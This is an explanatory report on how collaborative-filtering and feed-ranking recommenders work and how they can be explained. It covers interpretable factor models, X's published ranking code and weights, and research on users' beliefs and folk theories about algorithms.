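A service might tell users which of their own actions led to a recommendation, without trying to interpret the factors. This is easy in the item-based method, because the prediction is a weighted average of the user's ratings. It is harder in a factor model, which combines the user's history into an embedding. However, once the programme embeddings are fixed, Hu and colleagues' formula for a household's embedding depends only on what that household watched. They could therefore rewrite each prediction as a sum with one term for each programme in the household's history.

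For one household, the system recommended the dance contest *So You Think You Can Dance*. The five largest contributions came from *Hell's Kitchen*, *Access Hollywood*, *Judge Judy*, *Moment of Truth* and *Don't Forget the Lyrics*. Together these programmes made up only 36 percent of the prediction, an average of about 7 percent each. For two other recommendations to the same household, the top five contributed 40 and 35 percent. Many other programmes made up the rest. The explanation "Because you watched *Hell's Kitchen*" would be true, but if that programme's share was near the average, it would leave out more than nine tenths of the calculation.

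The contributions also do not show what would have happened if the household had not watched a given programme. In the formula, the similarity between two programmes depends on everything else the household has watched. Deleting *Hell's Kitchen* from the history would therefore change the weight of *Judge Judy* too. The programme embeddings, which the calculation takes as given, come from the viewing of all 300,000 households.

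Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025) go further in *From latent factors to language*, arguing that explanations based on viewing history do not faithfully represent a factor model, because the model does not directly use earlier films when it scores a new one. This criticism is fair for the explanations they tested, in which a language model received the titles and genres of films a person had liked and looked for connections to the recommended one. It applies less well to the sums of Hu and colleagues, which come from the factor model's own formula. Two explanations that begin "because you watched" can therefore differ greatly in how faithful they are, and a user cannot tell which is more faithful.

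### User types with ordinary ratings

The embeddings can be rotated freely because ordinary matrix factorisation allows any numbers, including negative ones. *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (Vu Thanh, Gillis and Lecron, 2022) restricts the numbers so that each has a plain meaning. Its model describes a small number of user types. Each type has a rating for every film, which must lie on the scale people use, such as 1 to 5. Each user is a mixture of types, with shares that cannot be negative and must add up to one.

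Suppose Ana is 80 percent type 1 and 20 percent type 2, and these types rate film D at 5 and 2. Her predicted rating is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4. Ana could check this herself, and both the percentages and the ratings would mean something to her. The model doesn't allow negative percentages or ratings, so it rules out a 90-degree turn, which would make her −20 percent type 1 and 80 percent type 2 and change type 1's rating of the film to −2.

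Smaller changes may still be possible. Suppose the two types rated another film 4 and 2, and Ana were 90 percent type 1. Her predicted rating would be 3.8. It would also be 3.8 if the types rated the film 5 and 1 and Ana were 70 percent type 1. The model could make the types more extreme in this way for every user and film, unless that pushed a type's rating off the scale. Type ratings of exactly 1 or 5 therefore help to determine the types. Users with no share in some types also help, because they prevent the model from making the types less extreme.

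Vu Thanh and colleagues prove that the solution is unique, apart from the order of the types, if there are enough ratings at both ends of the scale and enough zero shares, suitably spread out. They acknowledge that the proof does not cover tables with missing entries. Almost all entries in real interaction matrices are missing, so the result does not guarantee that Ana's 80 percent is the only figure that fits her ratings. In tests on complete tables generated from known factors, the method came closer to the true factors than a looser model that only rules out negative numbers, even when the proof's conditions did not hold.

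They measured accuracy on a million MovieLens ratings, using 500 people whom the models had not seen in training. The models received 80 percent of each person's ratings and predicted the rest. The figures below are typical errors in stars, with large errors counting for more:

| Number of types or factors | User types with bounded ratings | Unrestricted factors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
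| 5 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

With a single type, everyone is 100 percent that type and receives identical predictions, so the readable model does badly. From five types upwards, it is at least as accurate as the unrestricted model. Its large advantage at 50 and 100 types is weaker evidence than it appears, because the unrestricted model had no penalty on large values, which is meant to prevent this kind of deterioration. The comparison suggests that readability did not measurably reduce accuracy at the sizes where both models worked best. The experiment did not test the readable model against a well-tuned ordinary one or on data from a large service.

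A user type can also be hard to interpret, because it consists of a rating for every film in the catalogue and somebody has to work out what sort of person would give those ratings. Manderlier and colleagues, who later asked 326 people to judge explanations drawn from this model, consider it infeasible to do this by hand for large systems. They had a language model describe each type in at most 100 words. They gave it the films' genres as well as the type's ratings, though the recommender had never used genres. A description such as "enjoys dark comedies" may therefore be a good guess about a type rather than something the recommender calculated.

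### Factors tied to tags

Another approach starts from words that people already use. MovieLens members attach tags to films, such as "quirky" or "time travel", and GroupLens publishes scores from 0 to 1 for how well each tag fits each film. Loepp, Donkers and colleagues, in *Interactive Recommending with Tag-Enhanced Matrix Factorization (TagMF)*, require each film's embedding to be a weighted sum of its tag scores:

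prediction(u, i) = p(u) · Σ a(i,t) × θ(t)

Here a(i,t) is the score of tag t for film i, and θ(t) lists the weights that connect the tag to the latent factors. The system learns these weights and the user embeddings from ratings. It can then apply the weights in reverse to translate a user's embedding into tags, even if that user has never tagged a film. If training had produced a rotated version of the factors, the weights would have rotated with them and the translation would be the same.

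Some of the factors became easy to interpret. Two of the five most important were strongly linked to "fantasy". One of these had negative links to "action" and "violence", and its most representative film was *The Wizard of Oz*. The other had a positive link to "action", and its most representative film was the first *Star Wars*. A less clear factor, represented by *Amélie*, *Sin City* and *Magnolia*, was high on "visually appealing" and low on "classic", which most people would hardly recognise as their own taste.

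With 50 tags, the model had a lower error than standard matrix factorisation, regardless of the number of factors, though Loepp and colleagues describe the differences as rather small. They suspect that the standard model overfitted the small samples of users in these tests, so the advantage may not hold for a service with plenty of data.

The main drawback is that someone must supply the tags. The ratings file covered more than 27,000 films, but only 10,370 of them had tag scores. Those films accounted for about 99 percent of the ratings, so most viewers lose little. The films left out are almost all obscure, and those are the recommendations a user might most want explained. A short-video service, where new items arrive constantly, would have to generate its tags some other way.

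A subtler problem with the translated profile is that when there are more tags than factors, many different tag profiles correspond to the same embedding. The method picks the one with the smallest values overall. Loepp and colleagues tested a version with 25 tags and 20 factors on 46 people, so the profile shown to a participant was one of several that would have led to identical recommendations. Participants rated the transparency of the recommendations at 3.20 out of 5 with the standard model, 3.41 when they could also adjust tags, and 3.73 when they had started by choosing tags instead of rating films. These scores measure how transparent the system felt, and in the last case participants were also seeing recommendations based on tags they had just chosen.

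### Reading an ordinary model afterwards

More recently, several groups have tried to read embeddings without restricting the model that produces them. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rewrites an embedding as a different, usually longer, list of numbers in which most entries are zero. It learns to rebuild the original embedding from as few nonzero entries as possible. Keeping the number of nonzero entries low favours some directions over others, unlike the usual penalty in matrix factorisation. Researchers developed the technique for language models, where single entries often correspond to recognisable concepts.

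Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, applied an autoencoder to plain matrix factorisation of purchases from Amazon's fashion catalogue and rewrote each product's 20 factors as 50 new features. Earlier features tended to capture broad product categories and later ones finer distinctions, although neither the recommender nor the autoencoder was trained on category labels. Some features corresponded to women's products. Altering those features shifted the balance between men's and women's products in the recommendations but left the lists otherwise largely the same. The embeddings evidently encoded something close to gender, which a customer would not have noticed from the 20 original numbers.

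The numerical measure of coherence is weaker evidence because it tests only whether the products that activate a feature lie close together in the recommender's own embedding space, not whether a person would see what those products have in common.

In *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues at Amazon (2026) argue more generally that user embeddings can be interpreted, because each is approximately a weighted sum of a few patterns of behaviour, such as 0.7 times "dog lover" plus 0.3 times "new parent". To test whether an autoencoder could find such patterns, they invented 75, assigned two to six to each of 100,000 artificial users, and had a language model write matching purchase histories. The autoencoder recovered most of the patterns, however heavily they overlapped in the embeddings.

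Real users don't come with a list of true patterns to compare against. Kozaczuk and colleagues therefore had a language model name each feature from examples, then checked whether a search in ordinary words found suitable users in two public datasets. The search performed at least as well as the older methods they compared. It uses only features that the language model named with reasonable confidence, so part of the profile stays unlabelled. The researchers also note that any pattern can be split into finer ones or merged with another. Two readings of Ana's embedding could therefore give her different lists of interests without either being wrong. They apply the method to finding audiences, which is more immediately useful to a company than to the people in its database.

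In both of these studies, the autoencoder works on embeddings from a finished recommender, which can run without it. In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) build the autoencoder into the recommender, so every recommendation passes through the readable features. Many of these features matched concepts such as love stories or the films of David Lynch, and turning one up moved the recommendations toward that concept. An explanation that named the active features would therefore describe part of the actual calculation. Adding the autoencoder can leave accuracy intact, but Spišák and colleagues found that it harms some recommenders much more than others, and they criticise earlier work for assuming that it would suit any recommender.

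## How does a present-day feed choose what to show, and what does published code reveal?

The models described so far predict one response to each item, such as a rating. A large social media feed predicts dozens of responses to each post, combines them into a score and then reorders the posts by further rules. The best-documented example is X, formerly Twitter. It is the only major social network that has published parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

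### From thousands of posts to 35

A platform cannot run its most accurate model on every post each time someone opens the app. Retrieval therefore uses quick methods to pick candidates, ranking scores them more carefully, and a final stage assembles the feed. According to a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, all five platforms it compares use these three stages. They differ in how much retrieval draws on accounts the user has not chosen. TikTok picks videos because they resemble ones the user has watched, while about half of the candidates on X come from sources the user has chosen to see.

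JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walkthrough of the code that X published in August 2026, describes what happens when someone opens For You, the main feed. One component finds recent posts from accounts the person follows, and another searches for suitable posts from other accounts. Together they supply a few thousand candidates. The system scores these, keeps 50 and shows 35. The other 15 are spares in case later safety checks remove some posts.

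A post that retrieval misses cannot appear, however well it would have scored, so an explanation of the ranking covers only part of how posts are selected.

### Adding up the predictions

For each candidate, X's ranking model estimates about sixty quantities. They include the probability that the viewer will like the post, reply to it, copy its link, block its author or report it, and the number of seconds the viewer will spend on it. The system then multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds the results:

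score(u, i) = Σ w(k) × P(k, u, i)

Here P(k, u, i) is the predicted probability that user u will take action k on seeing post i, or the predicted number of seconds. The weight w(k) is X's setting for that action. In August 2026, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, a copied link 20 and each second of viewing 0.004. Suppose the model has made the following predictions for Ana about a photo and an argument over football:

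| | Weight | Photo: prediction | Photo: points | Argument: prediction | Argument: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Seconds of viewing | 0.004 | 5 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.04 |
| Score | | | 0.21 | | 0.24 |

The argument ranks first, although Ana is more than three times as likely to like the photo. If X lowered the weight of a reply from 5 to 2, the photo would score 0.18 and the argument 0.15, so the photo would rank first. The order switches at a weight of 3.5. Ana's tastes and the posts would not have changed, so she could not tell from her feed that X had changed a setting.

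The weights partly reflect what a company wants from its users. YouTube tries to maximise "valued watchtime", which combines how long a person will watch a video with how much they will value it. Facebook also counts the engagement a post might receive from other people if the user reshares it. According to JOPR, X's weights also account for how common each action is, because a rare action needs a larger weight to affect the score at all. A large weight therefore does not always mean that the platform values the action highly.

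This is clearest with reports, which had a weight of −234. If the model predicted a 1 in 2,000 chance that Ana would report the argument, the post would lose 0.117 points, nearly half its score. The formula uses the probability that this viewer will like or report the post, not the number of people who have already done so. Some users misread this, dividing 234 by 0.5 and concluding that one report cancels 468 likes. Past reports may still affect the score indirectly, through the data that train the model or separate moderation systems.

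### Rules applied after the sum

Several rules then change the scores or the order. Posts from accounts Ana doesn't follow keep 75 percent of their score. If she follows the photographer but not the author of the argument, the argument drops from 0.24 to 0.18 and the photo moves into first place. The same discount applies to replies and reposts from accounts she follows, but not to their original posts.

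Another rule stops one prolific author from filling the feed. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 percent and the third about 44 percent. Later posts keep less, to a minimum of 25 percent. A further step penalises posts that are too similar to one another. For exploration, X can also lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place. This helps with the cold start problem, but the person who receives the post may wonder why it was shown to them.

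X applies stricter safety rules to posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Following an author removes 26 checks, according to JOPR. A classifier that catches as much spam as possible will also catch some innocent posts, and wrongly hiding a stranger's post matters less than hiding one by somebody the user chose to follow. A post can therefore reach an author's followers while X withholds it from everyone else.

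Advertising can affect the order too. X identifies which posts advertisers are willing to appear beside, and may move ordinary posts so that each advertisement is next to suitable ones. Companies sometimes intervene more directly. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper cites leaked TikTok documents on "heating", a practice in which staff boost a video until it reaches a target number of views. Neither kind of change is caused by the viewer's own behaviour.

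### Where collaborative filtering survives

The feed still depends on collaborative filtering, although it has no visible table of neighbours. Bekavac and Mayer's *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) reports that the platform's 2025 code used SimClusters, a component that groups about 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities. The system scores how well a post suits a viewer by taking a dot product, as in matrix factorisation. It looks up one such score only for posts with at least nine likes, presumably because it needs data on who liked a post before it can place it in communities. X did not publish what the communities mean.

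In January 2026, X published a rewritten system built around a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. A transformer takes a sequence as input and learns how strongly each element should influence the interpretation of the others. X describes its model, Phoenix, as an adaptation of Grok-1, a language model from Musk's company xAI. Phoenix predicts how a person will respond to a post, rather than the next word, using their recent actions and a learned embedding of that person. X also uses Phoenix for retrieval. One network turns the viewer's data into an embedding, another does the same for posts, and the system looks for posts whose embeddings are close to the viewer's.

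Phoenix learns from the recorded behaviour of many people. If users who liked posts A and B often replied to post C, it can learn to predict that Ana will reply to C once she has liked A and B. Ben may have been one of those users, but, as in matrix factorisation, the system does not look up his record when predicting for Ana. Ana can change her recommendations quickly by acting differently, because her recent actions are an input. But the system also keeps her learned embedding, so those actions are not its only record of her taste.

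Phoenix scores each candidate post independently of the others, so X can store the scores and reuse them for three minutes. If Ana refreshes right away, she may get nearly the same feed, whatever she has done in the meantime.

Some newer systems generate recommendations instead of searching a catalogue for them. They give each item an identifier made of several numbers, such as 12-7-203, and similar items have identifiers that start with the same numbers. The model takes the identifiers of videos a person has watched and generates the next identifier one number at a time, much as a language model generates text. In 2025, engineers at YouTube described one such system, PLUM, and engineers at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou described another, OneRec, which uses a single model for both retrieval and ranking.

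The identifiers come largely from the content of the videos, but the model learns from many people's viewing which identifiers tend to follow one another, so it combines content-based and collaborative filtering. The identifiers are no easier to interpret than latent factors. Merging the stages also leaves fewer intermediate results for an outsider to inspect.

### What X has published

Twitter first released its code on 31 March 2023. Its owner, Elon Musk, wrote that anyone interested would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

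In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, Narayanan explained that Twitter's published code did not contain the rules for ranking posts, because models learn those from users' past behaviour. Twitter released code for training such models, but not the trained models or the data, which would have violated users' privacy. Narayanan also argued that data matter much more than code. Two models trained on the same data by different methods generally behave more alike than two trained by the same method on different data. *Twitter's Transparency Theater*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, quotes the center's Sol Messing as saying that people would need the model's features, parameters and data to understand the algorithm.

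Narayanan considered the list of weights the most important thing Twitter revealed. Engineers adjust the weights too often to keep them in the code, so the company had to publish them separately. Predicted negative feedback had a heavy weight, which suggested that users could improve their feeds by marking posts they did not want.

The code revealed that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. It could not show how many extra people saw those posts, because audience size is not proportional to score. For example, doubling the photo's score in Ana's feed would move the photo from second place to first, but doubling the score again would not change its position.

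Bekavac and Mayer examined a later version, from September 2025, with about 615,000 lines of code. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to the software or data behind it, checking that the published feed still used that software. They found 13 dead ends, where working code depended on something X had not released, including the ranking model and the set of 30 weights. The public code set all the weights to zero by default, and X kept the real values elsewhere, so running the formula with the published settings would give every post a score of zero.

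In their audit of the published code, Bekavac and Mayer found that X had removed the boosts for paying subscribers or left them in code that no longer ran. Paid verification was still an input to the ranking model, but they could not tell whether it raised or lowered a post's score.

The auditors also found that Grok could label the political leaning of each post. According to a comment in the code, this label did not affect recommendations, and the auditors found no published filter or ranking step that used it. But the software could count how many posts labelled left, right or neutral each viewer received. This counting was off by default, and the auditors could not establish whether X had turned it on or what it did with the counts.

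### How easily readers go wrong

Readers can also misinterpret published code. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to settings that existed only in the 2023 version, all in code that the 2025 feed no longer used. Some belonged to filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links. According to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* (2023), Messing noted that Twitter appeared to remove competitors' links. A reader who found the same filter two years later might have concluded that X was still using it. Messing also corrected people who mistook search-result settings for the feed's ranking formula.

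Expert commentary has contained such errors too. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, told Engadget that the 2023 system scored posts by actual likes, shares and replies, while the new one used predictions. But the 2023 system already used predicted probabilities, as Narayanan's account of its formula shows. Engadget also reported that a reply had been worth 27 retweets, but in Messing's original analysis, as Bekavac and Mayer report it, the figure was 27 likes.

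### The 2026 releases

On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to publish within a week all the code that selects posts and advertisements on X, and to do so again every four weeks (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). X released code on 20 January. Bessi (2026), who writes a newsletter on machine learning, found that it could be read but not run, and that it included no advertising code. X also withheld the weights, this time "for security reasons". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the release pretended to be transparent but didn't make an audit possible.

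X has since closed some of these gaps. On 15 May, X (2026) announced a version that outsiders could run from start to finish. The company published the weights, more of its filters and further details of its ranking system on 13 August. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, quoting a TechCrunch report, puts the new codebase at 10 to 15 times the size of the old one. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said outsiders could run the ranker themselves.

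Regular publication lets people follow changes they couldn't see before. Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of AI, wrote *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* around the end of November 2026. It lists five successive weights for the prediction that a viewer will mark a post "not interested". The penalty rose 29 percent, from 43.2 in August to 55.72. Mick also found new labels for posts that press people to reply. According to X's description, such posts earn no points for predicted replies. But one switch that controls this rule was missing from the public code, so Mick could only guess that the rule was in force.

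### Can the code explain one recommendation?

Publishing code helps people who study or regulate feeds. It can expose a rule such as the subscriber boost, correct a false belief such as the one about 468 likes, and show researchers what to ask for next. For each question the code leaves unanswered, Bekavac and Mayer make a specific request, such as to see how the scores of matched posts change when the author's verification is switched on and off. Laws that give researchers access to platform data could make such requests enforceable.

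A user usually has a narrower question, such as why a particular post appeared. If Ana asks this about the football argument, she can work out from the published weights that a 3 percent chance of a reply adds 0.15 points, but not that the model predicted 3 percent for her, or which of her actions led to that figure. Even if she ran the ranker herself, she would need the data X holds about her, the candidates available at that moment and the settings of any experiment that included her. With all of that, she would have a list of scores but would still have to work out which parts of her history had produced them.

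She would also have to trust that the published code is the code X runs. Slashdot readers questioned this within days of the August release. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk had promised in July that outside reviewers would check whether the running system matched the public version. Such a check would resolve the doubt only if it covered the live settings and models as well as the code, and if X repeated it as they changed.

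In August, X began testing a download that lists any labels it has applied to a user's account or posts over the past month, according to Social Media Today. The test covered a random group of accounts at least a year old. X said it wanted people to be able to find out whether it was limiting their reach and "why they see particular content". The download can help with the first question because it covers the user's own posts, but it doesn't explain why X showed them other people's posts.

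## What do users believe about how their recommendations are made?

Most users work out what a recommender does from what appears on their screens, and some do not realise that it is selecting anything.

### Facebook users and the missing posts

In the mid-2010s, Facebook's News Feed showed users only some of their friends' posts. To find out whether people knew this, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues interviewed 40 users in and around Champaign, Illinois, for *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]* (2015). They asked each participant whether a story would appear in their feed if a friend shared it with all her friends. Twenty-five people, or 62.5 percent, did not know about the filter and said that it would. When they missed a friend's post, they assumed they had scrolled too quickly or visited too seldom.

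The researchers then used FeedVis, a program they had written, to show participants one column with everything their friends had posted over the past week or less, beside another with only the posts that had reached their feed. Fifteen of the unaware participants were very surprised by how long the full column was. Eleven found that they had been wrong about particular friends. Seven had assumed that friends who never appeared in the feed did not post, and a few thought that a friend had left Facebook. Others had concluded that friends were deliberately keeping posts from them. The paper's title quotes a woman who had never seen a certain friend post anything and had decided that they weren't close. Her explanation fitted everything on her screen, so she had no reason to suspect a filter.

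Nineteen participants, including some who already knew about the filter, were dissatisfied or even angry about the posts they had missed. When they could sort their friends by whether their posts should appear rarely, sometimes or mostly, they moved an average of 43 percent of friends to a different group. But when they judged a sample of 20 individual posts, they moved only 17 percent between "shown" and "hidden". Many of the hidden posts were birthday greetings and exchanges between other people, and 21 participants came to appreciate the filter during the study.

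Thirty people answered a follow-up email two to six months later. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before. One felt "less snubbed" when a post got little response, knowing that not everyone would have seen it. Six were less satisfied, and the woman who had misjudged her friendship had stopped using Facebook because she felt lied to. Twenty-one of the 30 said they had started trying to influence what they saw, for example by choosing their likes more carefully. These results are self-reported, and the study had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the change FeedVis caused.

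The 15 participants who already knew about the filter had mostly worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others, and seven had reasoned that there was too much material for one feed. Only three had learned of it from other people or the news. All 15 had used at least one setting to adjust the feed. Years of membership made no noticeable difference to whether participants knew. The 15 included all seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group. Facebook shows managers how many people each post reaches, which had made them suspect that it was filtering posts.

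### Awareness in later surveys

Later surveys asked different questions, so their figures do not form a single trend. In a 2020 German survey reported by the University of Bristol, fewer than 60 percent of respondents knew that artificial intelligence ranks search results and tailors advertising on social media. Zarouali, Helberger and de Vreese surveyed 2,106 people in the Netherlands for *Investigating Algorithmic Misconceptions in a Media Context* (2021) and found that a significant part of the population had mistaken beliefs about algorithms in the media. These beliefs were more common among older people.

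In an October 2025 survey of 2,000 people in the UK, 40 percent said they did not understand how social media algorithms work, according to *Forced Feed* (2026), a report by Cybersmile, a foundation that campaigns for more user control. Sixty-nine percent wanted more insight into how algorithms decide what they see. The 40 percent figure measures how well people think they understand the algorithms, and those who said they did not understand them presumably knew they existed. In a survey of regular social media users in the UK and US, 70 percent of Gen Z respondents said they direct the algorithm, according to Decision Marketing's *Social media fans direct algorithms to a different beat*.

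The kind of unawareness Eslami and colleagues found is therefore probably less common now, at least among young people who use social media regularly, but it has not disappeared. According to the British communications regulator Ofcom, most people who get news through services such as social media and search engines do not fully understand how far those services decide which stories they see.

### Folk theories

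Once people know that a system is choosing for them, they start to explain its choices. Researchers call these explanations folk theories, which *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026) describes as "intuitive, informal theories" about what technological systems do and why. People form these theories by watching their own feeds, comparing their feeds with other people's, and listening to what others say.

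Many folk theories concern how to influence a feed. Some participants in Illinois believed that interacting with a friend would bring more of that friend's posts, so one avoided interacting with certain people. Others commented on their own posts because they thought comments would make the posts appear in more feeds. Users of the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu describe similar efforts in *Making Sense of Audience Change* (2026). To retrain their feeds, they click "not interested", block words and accounts, and search for topics they like. Some believe the system learns certain topics faster than others.

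Users are right that their interactions matter, but the details are hard to test. *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* uses the term "entanglement" for situations in which users cannot clearly connect what they did with how the feed responded. For example, someone who likes a post on X and refreshes at once may get nearly the same feed because of the stored scores, and conclude that likes have no effect. The opposite mistake is just as easy with collaborative filtering. A person's recommendations can change because somebody else rated a film, but people who look for the cause in their own recent behaviour will usually find something that seems to explain the change.

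Other theories are about motives. *Recommended Selves* (2026) describes Black Netflix users who reported in 2018 that their recommendations seemed intentionally tailored to their race. A collaborative recommender could produce such a pattern without any data on race, much as the fashion recommender described earlier learned something close to gender from purchases. Users who notice such a pattern may be right that it exists even if nobody intended it, and they cannot tell from the recommendations alone whether anyone did.

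Users' beliefs about motives also seem to vary with how satisfied they are. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, dissatisfied participants felt that algorithms had an agenda unrelated to their preferences. One of the most satisfied said, "I and I alone curate my own feed and content", but had also noticed that advertising might affect what the algorithm showed.

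### Whose behaviour do users think counts?

Some researchers ask people directly for their mental model of a recommender, the picture they use to predict what it will do. Ngo, Kunkel and Ziegler (2020), in *Exploring Mental Models for Transparent and Controllable Recommender Systems*, interviewed ten regular Netflix users aged 19 to 31. They looked for a comedy on their own accounts while thinking aloud, explained how they thought Netflix used their data, and then drew how they imagined the system worked. One drew a monster holding out films with many tentacles. Another drew a crowd of users connected to a figure who picked the film.

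Despite this variety, all ten described the same four steps, in which Netflix collects data, infers a profile of the user, compares items or users, and generates recommendations. This is a fair outline of many recommenders. The participants disagreed about the third step, where collaborative filtering differs from other methods. Three thought that Netflix compares items, by features such as the actors or by very narrow categories that users cannot see. Two thought that it compares users, and four combined the two ideas. All were unsure of the details. Netflix displayed a matching score beside its recommendations, which one participant read out as "91% match", adding "whatever that means". None of the participants knew what was being matched.

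The woman who drew the crowd thought Netflix might work like Amazon, which tells customers what other buyers of a product also bought. She understood the essential point, that other people's behaviour affects recommendations, but Amazon's label made her think of similar users, whereas its method compares products. Ngo and colleagues found that applying the Amazon model to Netflix also made people feel powerless, perhaps because users cannot influence what other customers buy.

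Another participant believed that Netflix based her recommendations partly on what her Facebook friends had watched. The researchers regard this as speculation without realistic evidence. The guess is understandable, since people often get recommendations from friends. But the methods described earlier give friends no special weight and rely most on strangers with similar records.

Several participants saw themselves as central to the process, which Ngo and colleagues call the "centrality of self". One man said that if he disliked Adam Sandler but kept watching his films, he shouldn't be surprised to be offered more of them. The woman who mentioned Facebook blamed her long searches on her own indecision, although she considered herself decisive in the supermarket.

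A larger study also found that users focus on their own behaviour when explaining recommendations. For *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021), Ghori, Dehpanah and colleagues interviewed 40 people recruited through Reddit and asked them to explain recommendations they found irrelevant or annoying. Most said the item resembled something they had watched, browsed or bought. One person searched through old Facebook posts for whatever had made Facebook "think I am depressed". Only some participants mentioned the preferences of similar users.

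Ghori and colleagues conclude that users have an "intuitive and sophisticated understanding" of recommenders. Their interviews only partly support this. People gave coherent reasons, but the researchers did not compare those reasons with what the systems had done. By contrast, *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (2020) reports that participants were well aware of YouTube's recommender but had only vague ideas about it and disagreed about which factors mattered. None of them used the term "collaborative filtering", though they could have understood the idea without knowing its name.

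People who believe that only their own interests affect their recommendations may try to fix them the wrong way. In the worked example, a low rating from Ben would probably have kept film D off Ana's list. Suppose Ana had seen the film at a friend's house, loved it, and wondered why her service never suggested it. If she believed that the service used only her own ratings, she might look for a mistake among them and change one. That would shift her other recommendations but leave Ben's rating in place.

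People also blame the person who posted something for effects that other users cause. Eslami and colleagues cite earlier research on Facebook users who blocked new mothers because they thought these women posted too many baby pictures. The pictures were actually prominent because they were popular with other users.

### Predicting an algorithm without knowing its code

Interviewers usually cannot tell whether a folk theory is right, because they do not know the platform's algorithm either. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* by building 25 feed-ranking algorithms themselves. They assigned 1,250 people in the United States to the algorithms, about 50 to each.

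The participants first studied a feed of political posts from Twitter, with posts the algorithm ranked very high at the top and posts it ranked very low at the bottom. They could see each post's text, date, likes, replies, retweets and views, but received no description of the algorithm. They then predicted which post in each pair of new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They learned whether each answer was correct during a practice round, but not in the final test. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

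Popowski and colleagues expected people to succeed only if an algorithm met three criteria. It had to be *available*, which means that the concept it uses comes readily to mind in that setting. It had to be *compact*, so that people could think of it as one concept instead of a collection of unrelated ones. And it had to be *aligned*, meaning that the algorithm applies the concept as the person would. The following examples come from the experiment:

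| What the algorithm put first | Available | Compact | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with the most likes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The most toxic posts, as scored by a moderation model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Posts with the most first-person pronouns | No | Yes | Yes |
| Posts with the highest value of likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | Yes | No | Yes |
| The most caring posts, as scored by a model of medium accuracy | Yes | Yes | No |

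Participants predicted correctly 85 percent of the time when the algorithm met all three criteria and 54 percent of the time otherwise. They were right 79.6 percent of the time on the hardest of the five algorithms that met all the criteria, and 61.6 percent of the time on the easiest of the other 20. Meeting only one or two criteria gave no clear advantage.

The technical complexity of a ranking method affected people's ability to predict its results much less than one might expect. People could predict rankings based on writing quality, even though a large language model had scored it, because they recognise good writing themselves. They were bad at predicting rankings based on a simple count of pronouns, because few people think to look for pronouns in a feed.

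Participants mainly struggled to find the right concept. Only 133 described their algorithm correctly or nearly so, and 125 of those had an algorithm that met all three criteria. Those who described it exactly made correct predictions 97.5 percent of the time. Among people whose algorithm ignored likes, replies and other engagement, 44 percent believed that it used them. Engagement counts appear under every post, and people already expect social media to promote popular posts.

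More than 50 participants added features to their theory after a practice question proved it wrong. One ended up with a theory that included views, retweets, the date, and whether the post was about Trump or Biden, but did not say how these combined. A theory like this is hard to refute because some combination of the features will fit almost any result. People may do the same on real platforms, explaining an odd recommendation by their searches one day and by advertising the next.

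People can predict an algorithm's results correctly without understanding how it works. One woman put the shorter post first and was right 87 percent of the time, although the algorithm she was predicting used the ratio of likes, retweets and views shown in the table. Length happened to correlate with that ratio in these posts. Similarly, a person may correctly expect more football videos after watching one but be wrong about why they appear.

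None of the rankings was personalised, so we can only infer how the results apply to collaborative filtering. Collaborative filtering seems to do poorly on availability, because users can see how many likes a post has but not which strangers have histories similar to their own. A large feed like X's, which combines many predictions, may also do poorly on compactness. Popowski and colleagues expect many platforms' algorithms to be hard to predict because they aren't compact.

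They also suggest, but did not test, a more hopeful possibility. Users might find personalised recommendations predictable by thinking "it picks what I like", which is a simple and familiar idea. The system's picks would then have to match what users think they like. The MovieLens study described earlier gives some reason for doubt, since members' ideas of their own taste clearly differed from the recommender's.

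The experiment also showed people posts that the algorithm had ranked very low, and FeedVis had done something similar for Facebook users. On an ordinary feed, people see only the posts the system selected, which makes it harder to work out how those differ from the ones it left out. But real users have months to form their theories, and the experiment took about 20 minutes.

### Does knowing more help?

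Educators and researchers often recommend teaching algorithmic literacy, which means being aware of algorithms, knowing how they work, and being able to evaluate and influence them. Zarouali and colleagues found that people who had learned about algorithms from the media, at school or through their own experience online had fewer misconceptions. However, having fewer misconceptions does not necessarily change what people do.

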